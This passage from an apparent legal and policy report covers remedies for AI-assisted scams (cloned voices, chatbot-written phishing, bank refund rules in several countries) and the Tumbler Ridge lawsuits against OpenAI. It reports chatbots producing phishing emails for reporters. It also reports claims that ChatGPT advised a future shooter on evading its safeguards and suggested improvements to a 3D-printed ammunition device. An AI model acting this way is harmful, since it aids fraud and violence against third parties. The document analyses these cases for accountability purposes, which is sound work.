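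A data-protection authority can sometimes help against users too. In Poland, primary school pupils used an AI app to make nude pictures of a classmate who was under 15. Wróblewski, the head of Poland's data-protection authority, reported a suspected crime under the country's data-protection act. Prosecutors had at first refused to open a case, despite several reports, but took it up again after he pressed them.

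US federal law gives people no general right to see, correct or erase the data a company holds about them, though it does give them some narrower rights. If a background-check company told an American hospital that a nurse had a conviction she didn't have, she could dispute the entry under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the company would usually have to investigate within 30 days. If a general-purpose chatbot gave a recruiter the same false information, she could not normally use that act against the company that runs it.

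Some states go further. California gives its residents a right to correct inaccurate personal information, and since 2025 its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. But the law excludes much publicly available information, and if a company refuses a correction, a Californian can't sue over the refusal and can only ask the state to act. In a state with no such law, an American in Holmen's position would be left with defamation law.

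## Cloned voices and scam scripts: who repays the victim

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, Florida, answered the phone and thought she heard her daughter sobbing. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. "I know my daughter's cry," Brightwell told a local television station, according to The Independent. A man posing as a public defender then asked for $15,000 in bail. Creative Collaboration's *Scammers are cloning voices and targeting everyone from grandmas to politicians* (2025) reports that Brightwell put the cash in a box. Her daughter, April Munroe, was in a nearby suburb the whole time. Munroe later started a GoFundMe page to recover the money.

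Reports differ on some details. The Independent reports that the call appeared to come from Munroe's own number. In FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller says the number is unfamiliar because the authorities had taken her phone. There is also no published analysis of the audio. Munroe says AI cloned her voice, while the AI Incident Database's entry *Sharon Brightwell* calls the clone "purported". Scammers made tearful calls to grandparents long before voice cloning existed, and a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's crying for her child's. If Brightwell sued the company behind the alleged clone, she would first have to prove that the voice was cloned.

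### Nine emails and 108 volunteers

Chatbots can also help with written scams. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025), reporters asked six chatbots (Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) for phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving away personal details. Grok wrote one with a warning that it "should not be used in real-world scenarios", according to Carrier Management (2025), which carried the report. The other five refused many of the requests, but the reporters still got several dozen emails, along with advice on the best time of day to send them.

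Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, then sent nine of the emails to 108 older Americans who had agreed to take part. About 11% clicked. Two emails by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude drew clicks, while those by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. Heiding left Gemini out of this part of the test, and Google retrained it in response to the reporters' findings, according to International Finance.

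A dozen clicks are far too few to rank the chatbots, and Reuters did not try to. All nine emails came from chatbots, so the test can't show whether a human scammer would have done worse. It also measured clicks rather than losses. But a scammer who sends a million emails can succeed with a click rate far below 11%.

The tested models are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on their successors. Newer models write better and can carry out long tasks on their own, so one that complied would probably be more useful to a scammer. They may also refuse more often, but better refusals in the big companies' chatbots have a limited effect because a scammer can switch to an open-weight model.

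### Which model wrote it?

An email doesn't carry the name of the model that wrote it. Some providers can add a statistical watermark to text by nudging the model's word choices in a pattern that a detector recognises. The text must be fairly long for this to work, and rewriting it weakens the watermark. A victim would also need access to the right provider's detector, and a scammer could avoid the watermark by choosing a model without one.

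Audio is sometimes easier to trace. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in a clone of President Biden's voice. Pindrop, a voice-security company, compared the recording with samples from many speech generators and concluded that it was made with tools from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Pindrop could make this comparison because the same message went to thousands of people and some of them had a recording. Someone who answers a scam call at home usually has only their memory of it.

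Even with a recording, the victim might have identified only one of several tools. A scammer can write the script with one company's chatbot, clone the voice with another's software and fake the caller's number with a third's. Each company can argue that the scammer would have managed without its product. The chatbot's provider has a particularly good argument, since a scammer could easily write "Mum, I've had an accident" himself.

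Another obstacle is that the loss is purely financial. US courts often refuse negligence damages for such losses when the two sides had no contract or special relationship, partly because one careless act could cost an unlimited number of strangers money. The EU's new product liability rules don't cover purely financial losses either. Munroe might have her own claim over the use of her voice, but that would not repay her mother.

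The money is much easier to trace than the script. Two payment firms hold records of a bank transfer's sender, recipient, amount and time. A law can require those firms to repay the victim without anyone having to find out whether the scammer used an AI model, or which one.

### A loss of £20,000 in Britain

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has had a rule requiring payment firms to repay victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which someone deceives a customer into sending a payment. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains that the rule replaced a voluntary code and made the sending and receiving firms share the cost.

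Suppose a retired man in Leeds gets a call in his grandson's cloned voice and sends £20,000 to an account at another British bank. He uses Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday UK transfers. The next morning he rings his grandson, discovers the scam and reports it to his bank.

The bank normally has five business days to repay him. It can pause that deadline to ask for more information, but it must decide within 35 business days. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. The bank that received the money then reimburses it for half of what it paid him. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, so his whole loss is within the limit. If he had lost £100,000, he would have no right to the last £15,000, although Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) notes that banks may choose to pay more.

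| What happened | He gets | His bank pays | The receiving bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| His bank deducts the full excess | £19,900 | £9,950 | £9,950 |
| He was vulnerable in a way that made him easier to deceive | £20,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| His bank proves gross negligence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| He sent the money to an account abroad | Nothing under the rule | Nothing | Nothing |
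| He handed over cash, as Brightwell did | Nothing under the rule | Nothing | Nothing |

Gross negligence is much more than ordinary carelessness, and the bank has to prove it. If its staff had told him this was almost certainly a scam and he had sent the money anyway, the bank might be able to prove it. The bank probably could not refuse to repay him just because he didn't call his grandson first, though in a US negligence lawsuit, not calling could count against him. The exception for gross negligence does not apply if he was vulnerable in a way that left him less able to protect himself.

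He would also get nothing if he had been part of the fraud, or if he was in a dispute with a genuine seller. He generally has to claim within 13 months of his last payment to the scammer. If his bank turns him down, he can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers.

There are reasons to charge the receiving bank, even though this may seem unfair because it never spoke to the victim. It opened the account that the scammer used, and it is often the only firm that can see large sums arrive from strangers and leave within minutes. Before the rule, it had little financial reason to look for these transfers.

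The rule gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, but the AI companies whose models helped the scammer pay nothing, so the rule gives them no similar reason to stop suspicious requests.

### What British banks have repaid

Banks and other payment firms returned £316 million in the first 18 months, up to 31 March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That was 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. They closed 82% of claims within five business days. In the first quarter of 2026 they repaid £72.6 million, more than in any earlier quarter.

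Before the rule, a victim's chance of being repaid depended heavily on their bank. The regulator found a gap of 61 percentage points between the best and worst repayment rates among the 14 largest banking groups (Payment Expert, 2026).

The 88% overstates a new victim's chances of being repaid. Customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and almost a third did not qualify. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, an evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026) found that the repayment rate had risen from 54% to 65% for all claims and stood at 97% for claims the rule covers. The 65% is a better estimate for someone who doesn't yet know whether the rule covers her.

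Small losses can also go unrepaid. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that the most common scams in a survey by the regulator were purchases of less than £200. A person who paid £90 for a concert ticket that didn't exist may get nothing back once the excess is deducted.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Critics of automatic refunds worry that customers will stop checking whom they pay if the bank covers the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The regulator says there is no sign of it and points out that firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. In the first quarter of 2026 the share was 2%.

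The figure is weak evidence because it counts the banks' decisions, and a bank has to prove gross negligence before it can refuse to repay. Customers could become much more careless without many of them reaching that threshold. The regulator's survey of more than 1,500 adults addresses the question more directly. In it, victims who got their money back said they felt more vigilant afterwards. But people who have just lost money to a scammer are likely to say that whether or not they behave differently, and the worry is mostly about customers who have never been scammed.

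The figures on overall losses are mixed. Frontier Economics found that payment fraud fell by £73 million in the rule's first year and estimated a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million after firms' extra costs. But UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to APP fraud rose 19% last year to £576.4 million, according to Seers's Reuters report, *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*.

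Both figures could be right because they count different things. For example, the regulator's data cover only Faster Payments within the country, while UK Finance's may include transfers abroad. UK Finance also fairly criticises the £73 million figure, arguing that the evaluation misses scams that victims discover late. Romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before realising what has happened, so many of the frauds that began in the first year may not have surfaced yet.

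But this doesn't show that refunds caused the increase. Better scams would also raise losses, as would more advertising by scammers on social media, which the banks blame. The chance of a refund may also have led some victims to report losses they would once have kept quiet about.

The moral hazard objection seems especially weak for cloned voices. A man who thinks his grandson is in a police cell is not calculating whether his bank will refund him. Moral hazard is more plausible when a buyer is tempted by a half-price games console from an unknown seller, but the £100 excess already leaves that buyer with much of the loss.

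### The same loss in the United States

Suppose a woman in Ohio gets the same kind of call and sends about $27,000 from her banking app, which is £20,000 at the exchange rate Reuters used for the British figures. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, protects her against unauthorised transfers, which it defines as transfers that someone else starts without her actual authority and that bring her no benefit. She started this one herself, so her bank owes her nothing under the rule, however convincing the cloned voice was.

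If the caller instead persuaded her to read out a security code and used it to move the money himself, the transfer is unauthorised, even though she gave him the code. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning what happened, she generally bears at most $50 and gets back about $26,950. If she waits longer, her share can rise to $500. It can be far more if she fails to report the transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer, and her carelessness with the code doesn't increase her share.

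So whether a victim is repaid depends on who made the transfer. This distinction made more sense in 1978, when Congress passed the law with stolen cards and faulty machines in mind. Banks can still reasonably defend it by arguing that they did exactly what their customer told them to. But the two women in Ohio lost the same amount to the same trick, and the one who gave away her security code ended up $26,950 better off than the one who made the transfer herself.

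Regulation E does not cover most bank wires, which people often use for large sums. Neither it nor the British rule covers cash, so neither would have helped Brightwell. Since 2023, banks in the Zelle payment network have refunded some victims of impostor scams under the network's own rules, though Regulation E does not require it.

### The EU: refunds for fake banks, not fake daughters

The European Union will soon have a refund rule narrower than Britain's. Negotiators agreed on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December and that the full Parliament is due to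 vote on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from autumn 2028.

Article 59 gives a consumer a full refund, with no cap or excess, if a scammer pretended to be her bank and used a channel that appeared to belong to it, such as the bank's telephone number. She has to notify the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. In the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the bank then has 15 business days to pay her or explain its refusal, and it has to prove any fraud or gross negligence on her part.

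The repayment rule doesn't cover victims of scammers who clone a daughter's voice or pose as a police officer or investment adviser. This limit is understandable, because a bank can do something about people who imitate its calls and messages but can't protect every customer's family from imitation. It still excludes a large and growing group of victims. Portuguese police said in November that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts, which scammers use to ask the owner's relatives for money, had almost tripled since September.

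Article 65 may help some of them. A bank must suspend a payment if it has "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud. If it lets such a payment through, the customer does not bear the loss unless she acted fraudulently, and the bank has to prove that it followed the article. Suppose a widow in Porto who has never sent anyone more than €500 transfers €23,000 to an account that her bank has already linked to two other scams. She would have a strong case even though the caller posed as her son, and a much stronger one than someone who often makes large transfers. Courts will have to decide how unusual a payment must look before a bank has to suspend it, and until they do, this remedy is far less dependable than Britain's.

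Other parts of the regulation aim to prevent the payment. Telephone companies must take measures against faked caller numbers. Customers will be able to set their own spending limits. If someone raises a limit by phone or in an app, the increase takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default, which gives the customer time to call the relative whose voice may have been cloned.

Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will also have to compensate a bank that has refunded a customer. René Repasi, who negotiated the regulation for the Parliament, called this a win in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, but the rule may apply less often than that suggests. The obvious case is a deepfake of a celebrity promoting an investment, but Article 59 gives the investor no refund, so the bank will often have nothing to recover from the platform.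 The rule also doesn't cover phone calls, which involve no platform.

### Australia: a refund if a company fell short

Australia is making more kinds of company responsible. On 28 May 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) announced that banking, telecommunications and key digital platforms would be the first sectors under its Scams Prevention Framework. Companies in these sectors must prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

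Under the British rule, repayment depends on what happened to the customer, whereas under the Australian one it depends mostly on what the companies did. Several of the duties require only "reasonable steps", as Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* explains, and codes for each sector will define those steps. A bank that took every reasonable step may owe the victim nothing. The man from Leeds would therefore be less certain of repayment in Melbourne. The Australian government has proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, but it has not settled this yet.

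In return, he could take a complaint about his bank, his telephone company and a social network to one free service, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. It is the single outside body for these disputes, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC, the country's financial regulator. The companies had to join it by 1 September 2026. Victims will also be able to sue for damages, and a company that breaks its duties risks a penalty of up to A$50 million, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

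Unlike the British rule, this could apply to a platform that kept running a scammer's advertisements after several warnings. A company that only sells voice clones or runs a chatbot doesn't obviously belong to any of the three sectors.

### The FTC drops the suppliers

US regulators have considered making suppliers liable for tools used in impersonation scams. Since April 2024, an FTC rule has banned impersonating a business or a government body. When the FTC finalised that rule, it also proposed two additions in its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). One would forbid impersonating individuals, and the other would make companies liable for supplying goods or services if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. The FTC gave AI deepfakes as one reason for acting.

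The FTC said at the time that US law already prohibited both practices. A specific rule would still help victims, because the agency could get court-ordered refunds much more easily. Victims could not sue under the rule themselves, but if the FTC won a case against a supplier, there would be a company to repay them, whereas the scammer has often disappeared.

In December 2024 the FTC announced it would not proceed with the part about suppliers "at this time". The notice in the Federal Register (2024) gives no reason beyond "further consideration", but it lists the objections. TechNet, a group of technology executives, asked whether companies would have to police the misuse of their products and whether this would discourage useful tools. The think tank TechFreedom raised Section 230. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, argued that the FTC had not identified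 any supplier that had itself passed on a false statement. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with many investments in generative AI, supported the ban on impersonating individuals but objected to the "reason to know" standard.

That last objection has some merit. Any company that sells voice cloning to the public knows a few of its customers are scammers, but usually not which ones. If that general knowledge were enough, the company could be liable for every fraud committed with its product. The FTC could have dealt with this by limiting the rule to tools marketed for deception and to customers the company had already received a specific report about. Instead, it dropped the whole provision, which also spared suppliers who ignore such reports.

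The proposed ban on impersonating individuals survived, and the FTC held a hearing on it on 17 January 2025 but had apparently not adopted it by early December 2026. A petitioner has also asked the agency to narrow the existing rule to cover only people who "knowingly" impersonate a business or government body, according to PRIA's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams*. The comment period ended in February 2025, and no decision has been reported.

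The man who asked Brightwell for bail may well have broken the existing rule by posing as a public defender, because public defenders in Florida are state officials, but the FTC would still have to find him to enforce it.

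## Tumbler Ridge: whether a provider must warn those in danger

A company that sells voice clones rarely knows which customers are scammers, but OpenAI had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. It closed the account but did not tell the police. Survivors, bereaved families and the province are now suing OpenAI in California.

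On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that around two dozen people were injured.

### What OpenAI admits and what it denies

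On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed it for violations of the usage policy and possible referral to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary added that the company would report the first account under its current criteria.

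The plaintiffs give a different account of the review. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that managers overruled them. The newer complaints blame Chris Lehane's public relations and politics team and allege that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. They make this allegation "on information and belief", which means the lawyers think it is true but can't yet prove it.

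Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself. The parts of his statement that appear in Bond's report and in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. Whether they did matters more than who overruled them, because if OpenAI's own specialists saw a credible threat, the company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen violence.

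### Thirty-eight lawsuits

Families of people killed or injured filed seven suits in April. Among them was the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with catastrophic injuries. On 2 September, another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints. That brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

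The April suits accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting, and the September ones make similar claims. The province filed the 38th suit on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not calling the RCMP and that it promoted ChatGPT as safe when its protections were inadequate. The families and survivors are suing over their own losses. The province would spend any proceeds on the community, including a replacement for the school where the shooting happened, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

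OpenAI first responded that the cases were in the wrong country. US judges can dismiss a case that a foreign court is much better placed to hear (the doctrine of forum non conveniens). *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions in which the company argued that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

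The choice of court could greatly affect what the families get. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and inflation has raised the cap to somewhat more than C$400,000. British Columbia's wrongful-death law has traditionally covered mainly financial losses, which are small when a child dies. A California jury could award much more, although the judge might apply British Columbia's law even there. There are no reports of a ruling on these motions.

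### A therapist's duty to a stranger

US law doesn't generally require people to warn strangers of danger. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist he was going to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. His doctors decided he needed to be hospitalized and alerted the campus police. The police found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

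In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled, in a lawsuit brought by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, that therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 US states that now require therapists to warn or protect and another 17 that permit them to. In California, a therapist can fulfil the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

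Lior thinks the same reasoning could extend to AI companies. Fortune (2026) also finds the argument appealing, because the companies have special knowledge of threats and can act on them. But in *Tarasoff*, knowledge alone was not enough to create a duty to warn. The campus police also knew about Poddar's threat, and the court rejected the claim against them because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

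### Is a chatbot's provider like a therapist?

OpenAI argued in a further motion to dismiss on 7 December that it did not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

Unlike OpenAI, a therapist is trained to judge whether a patient is dangerous, and sees a few dozen patients rather than hundreds of millions. A therapist also owes patients confidentiality, informed consent and a professional standard of care. *When ChatGPT becomes your therapist*, in the Prince Albert Daily Herald, points out that none of these duties apply to a chatbot, even though people confide in it in much the same way. OpenAI can argue that it would be odd to give it a therapist's duty to warn strangers in danger but none of a therapist's duties to patients.

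On the other hand, the main argument against a duty in *Tarasoff* was confidentiality, and that argument is weaker here. Lior argues that the law's poor protection of users' privacy makes it easier to require a warning. OpenAI also had some control over Van Rootselaar's access to ChatGPT, and it had set up a team to decide when to call the police. Still, a court would have to go well beyond the existing cases to find a special relationship between a provider and every user who confides in its chatbot.

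The plaintiffs may not need to prove a special relationship if they can show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced to find him, and one forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable, even though it had no special relationship with the teenagers or the victim, because its contest had created the danger.

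The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources for at least one of its two articles, reported this autumn that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its safeguards. ChatGPT also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, and later suggested improvements. If the records confirm this, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI did more than stay silent. They could also argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed, as the plaintiffs in the Grok class action argue about Grok.

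### What OpenAI knew, and about whom

The plaintiffs' case is strongest on what OpenAI knew, at least for the first account. OpenAI admits that people read the conversations and considered calling the police. By contrast, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a Florida lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning.

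An automated flag is weaker evidence that a company knew of a danger if no employee read it. Lior discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit over a user's suicide. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the man's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. If no employee saw those flags, a court would have to decide whether software can "know" something on a company's behalf, or whether the company was careless not to look.

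Van Rootselaar's second account raises a similar problem. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the shooting, so the plaintiffs would need to show that the company should have found it earlier. *Tarasoff* covers what a therapist "should" have determined, but it concerned the assessment of a patient in treatment. Holding a company responsible for failing to recognise a banned user who had come back would go much further.

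The requirement of an identifiable victim may be the hardest to meet. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a violent young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, local parents or the offender's mother. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because the offender had not threatened any particular child.

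The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to distinguish that case. The town has one secondary school, so the group of likely victims is fairly small, but that helps the plaintiffs only if the conversations pointed to the school. Neither side's public account of the June 2025 review mentions the school. O'Leary explained in the letter that OpenAI has loosened its criteria because a dangerous user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack, which suggests that the conversations may not have pointed to the school.

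If OpenAI gets the cases moved to Canada, the plaintiffs will have an easier time showing that there was an identifiable victim and a harder time establishing a duty to warn. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a lawyer sent a client charged with aggravated sexual assault to a psychiatrist, and the client described in detail his plan to kidnap and murder sex workers in one district of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a group of potential victims could be specific enough to justify disclosure, but it allowed the psychiatrist to reveal the plan without requiring him to.

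### Would a call have prevented the shooting?

The province alleges in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." To win, it must prove that a call probably would have prevented it. In *Tarasoff*, the police received a warning about Poddar but let him go.

A call in June 2025 would have come eight months before the attack. Canadian police can get a warrant to seize someone's guns if there are safety concerns, and in an emergency they can act without one. Whether the RCMP would have done so depends on what was in the conversations, what officers already knew about her, and which guns she had access to. Even if police had seized those guns, she might have found another by February. But they might also have spoken to her mother or the school, who could then have watched her more closely. The plaintiffs have a plausible case on this point, but they will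 need evidence from the RCMP about what its officers do with such reports.

OpenAI can also argue that the shooting was a superseding cause, because Van Rootselaar chose to do it. This argument is weak if the court has found a duty to warn. Such a duty exists to protect people from someone else's violent choice, so it would be meaningless if that choice always ended the company's responsibility.

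The shooter's choice could still greatly reduce what OpenAI pays. In California, a negligent defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for grief, even if the other wrongdoer acted deliberately. If a jury awarded two parents $5 million for the loss of their daughter's companionship and put 90% of the fault on the shooter and 10% on OpenAI, the company would owe them $500,000. They would have to claim the other $4.5 million from the estate of the shooter, who was 18 and probably did not leave that much.

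Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence. In California it generally requires that the defendant knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial help. OpenAI says it found no imminent plan, and closing her account is hard to count as helping her. The plaintiffs would probably have to rely on what ChatGPT told her, and a court would have to decide whether anyone at OpenAI knew about those replies.

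### Eighteen hundred refusals

In its December motion, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also disputed that updates in autumn 2025 had made violent content easier to get. According to OpenAI, she complained about the updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

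The fall in use could help OpenAI on causation, because it suggests that she relied less on ChatGPT as the attack approached. The number of refusals is less helpful without the total number of requests, and a single harmful answer could matter more than all the refusals. The figure may even help the plaintiffs, who can ask why 1,800 requests that the system treated as unacceptable led to only one known review. If many of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI will have to explain why they didn't lead its staff to that account before the shooting.

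### Who gets to read the conversations

A plaintiff in a US federal court has to allege enough facts to make the claim plausible before she can demand the defendant's documents. This is a serious obstacle for someone who never used the system. The parents of a student at the school could not have known that ChatGPT was involved, let alone that OpenAI's staff had discussed calling the police. They found out from a Wall Street Journal report, without which there might have been no lawsuits. OpenAI then confirmed the ban to the technology news site BetaKit, according to the site's article *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

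Official bodies have had trouble getting the records too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and its dealings with the shooter. The company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked a B.C. court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). When the province sued, Sharma said OpenAI had also refused to give her government the conversations.

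The plaintiffs have since obtained the logs, and the province attached a complete set to its complaint. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep them secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, writing that a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published so much, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons. The parties must still propose redactions to the full logs.

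Judge Corley also held that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, which could help other non-users. The Act, a US law from 1986, generally bars email and messaging services from disclosing the contents of users' messages, and it has no exception for civil lawsuits. If it covered chatbots, a victim could not simply subpoena the conversations from the provider, and a dead user can't consent to their release. Another company might make a better argument that the Act applies, so the ruling doesn't settle the question.

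Even the full logs won't show what OpenAI's investigators recommended in June 2025. For that, the plaintiffs will need the company's internal messages.

### The cost of a wide duty

A duty to warn could also harm people who were never going to hurt anyone. In a newspaper column, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) warns that low reporting thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could lead police to investigate innocent people. He adds that the same standards would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage.

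Suppose, as an illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. Its software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. That makes about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users is dangerous. If the company reported every flagged user, the police would waste most of the time they spent on the reports, and some of their visits would go badly, particularly for people in a mental-health crisis. Other users might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts they didn't intend to act on.

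Now suppose that trained staff read the flagged conversations, clear 99% of the innocent users and miss none of the dangerous ones. The company would report 1,090 people, and 90 of them, about one in 12, would be planning an attack. Real reviewers would do worse, since even experienced therapists are poor at predicting violence. But a duty that begins only after staff review a conversation is far less intrusive than one that begins with the flag.

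Lior favours a fairly narrow duty of this kind, limited to conversations that a company's own systems flag. She acknowledges that a company might monitor less if its duty depends on what it knows, although she expects courts to reject deliberate blindness. She is also concerned about government surveillance, because a law that made companies search private conversations for the police might violate the US Constitution's limits on searches.

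The privacy objection is persuasive against a general duty to look for dangerous users, but it is much weaker in a case like this one, where OpenAI had already read the conversations and closed the account. A rule requiring a company to call the police when its own trained reviewers find a credible threat to other people's lives would need no extra monitoring. But it might not help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs unless they can prove that OpenAI's reviewers found such a threat.

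### When to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user to the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI still requires the risk to be "imminent and credible", but applies those words more loosely. A user no longer has to mention a target, method and time to meet the threshold, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised Canada a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and more openness about its reports to the police.

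OpenAI has not said exactly when it loosened the criteria. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had brought in experts to refine them "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked for the date and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). The date could matter in court, because the US rule that limits evidence of later fixes covers only changes made after the injury. If OpenAI changed the criteria in, say, October 2025, the plaintiffs could use the change to show that the old ones were too strict. They could also ask why nobody applied the new criteria to accounts that the company had banned only a few months earlier.

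In March, Solomon asked for such a check. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that he wanted OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest technology law clinic, says his talks with the company also raised the idea of having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. These experts would have no brand to protect, but more people would see users' private conversations.

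Geist would first have companies publish their criteria for telling the police and report each year how often they do it. If the criteria prove too strict, the government could then set uniform ones. Disclosure alone would have done little for the people at the school, but it would let outsiders see whether a company reports ten users a year or ten thousand, which is hard to judge from a phrase like "imminent and credible".

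On 10 June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and would set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety group in Canada, said how well the bill works depends on the details. A crisis protocol could mean anything from showing the user a helpline number to calling the police. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what British Columbia had wanted.

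## Reporting harm to a provider, and being told of it

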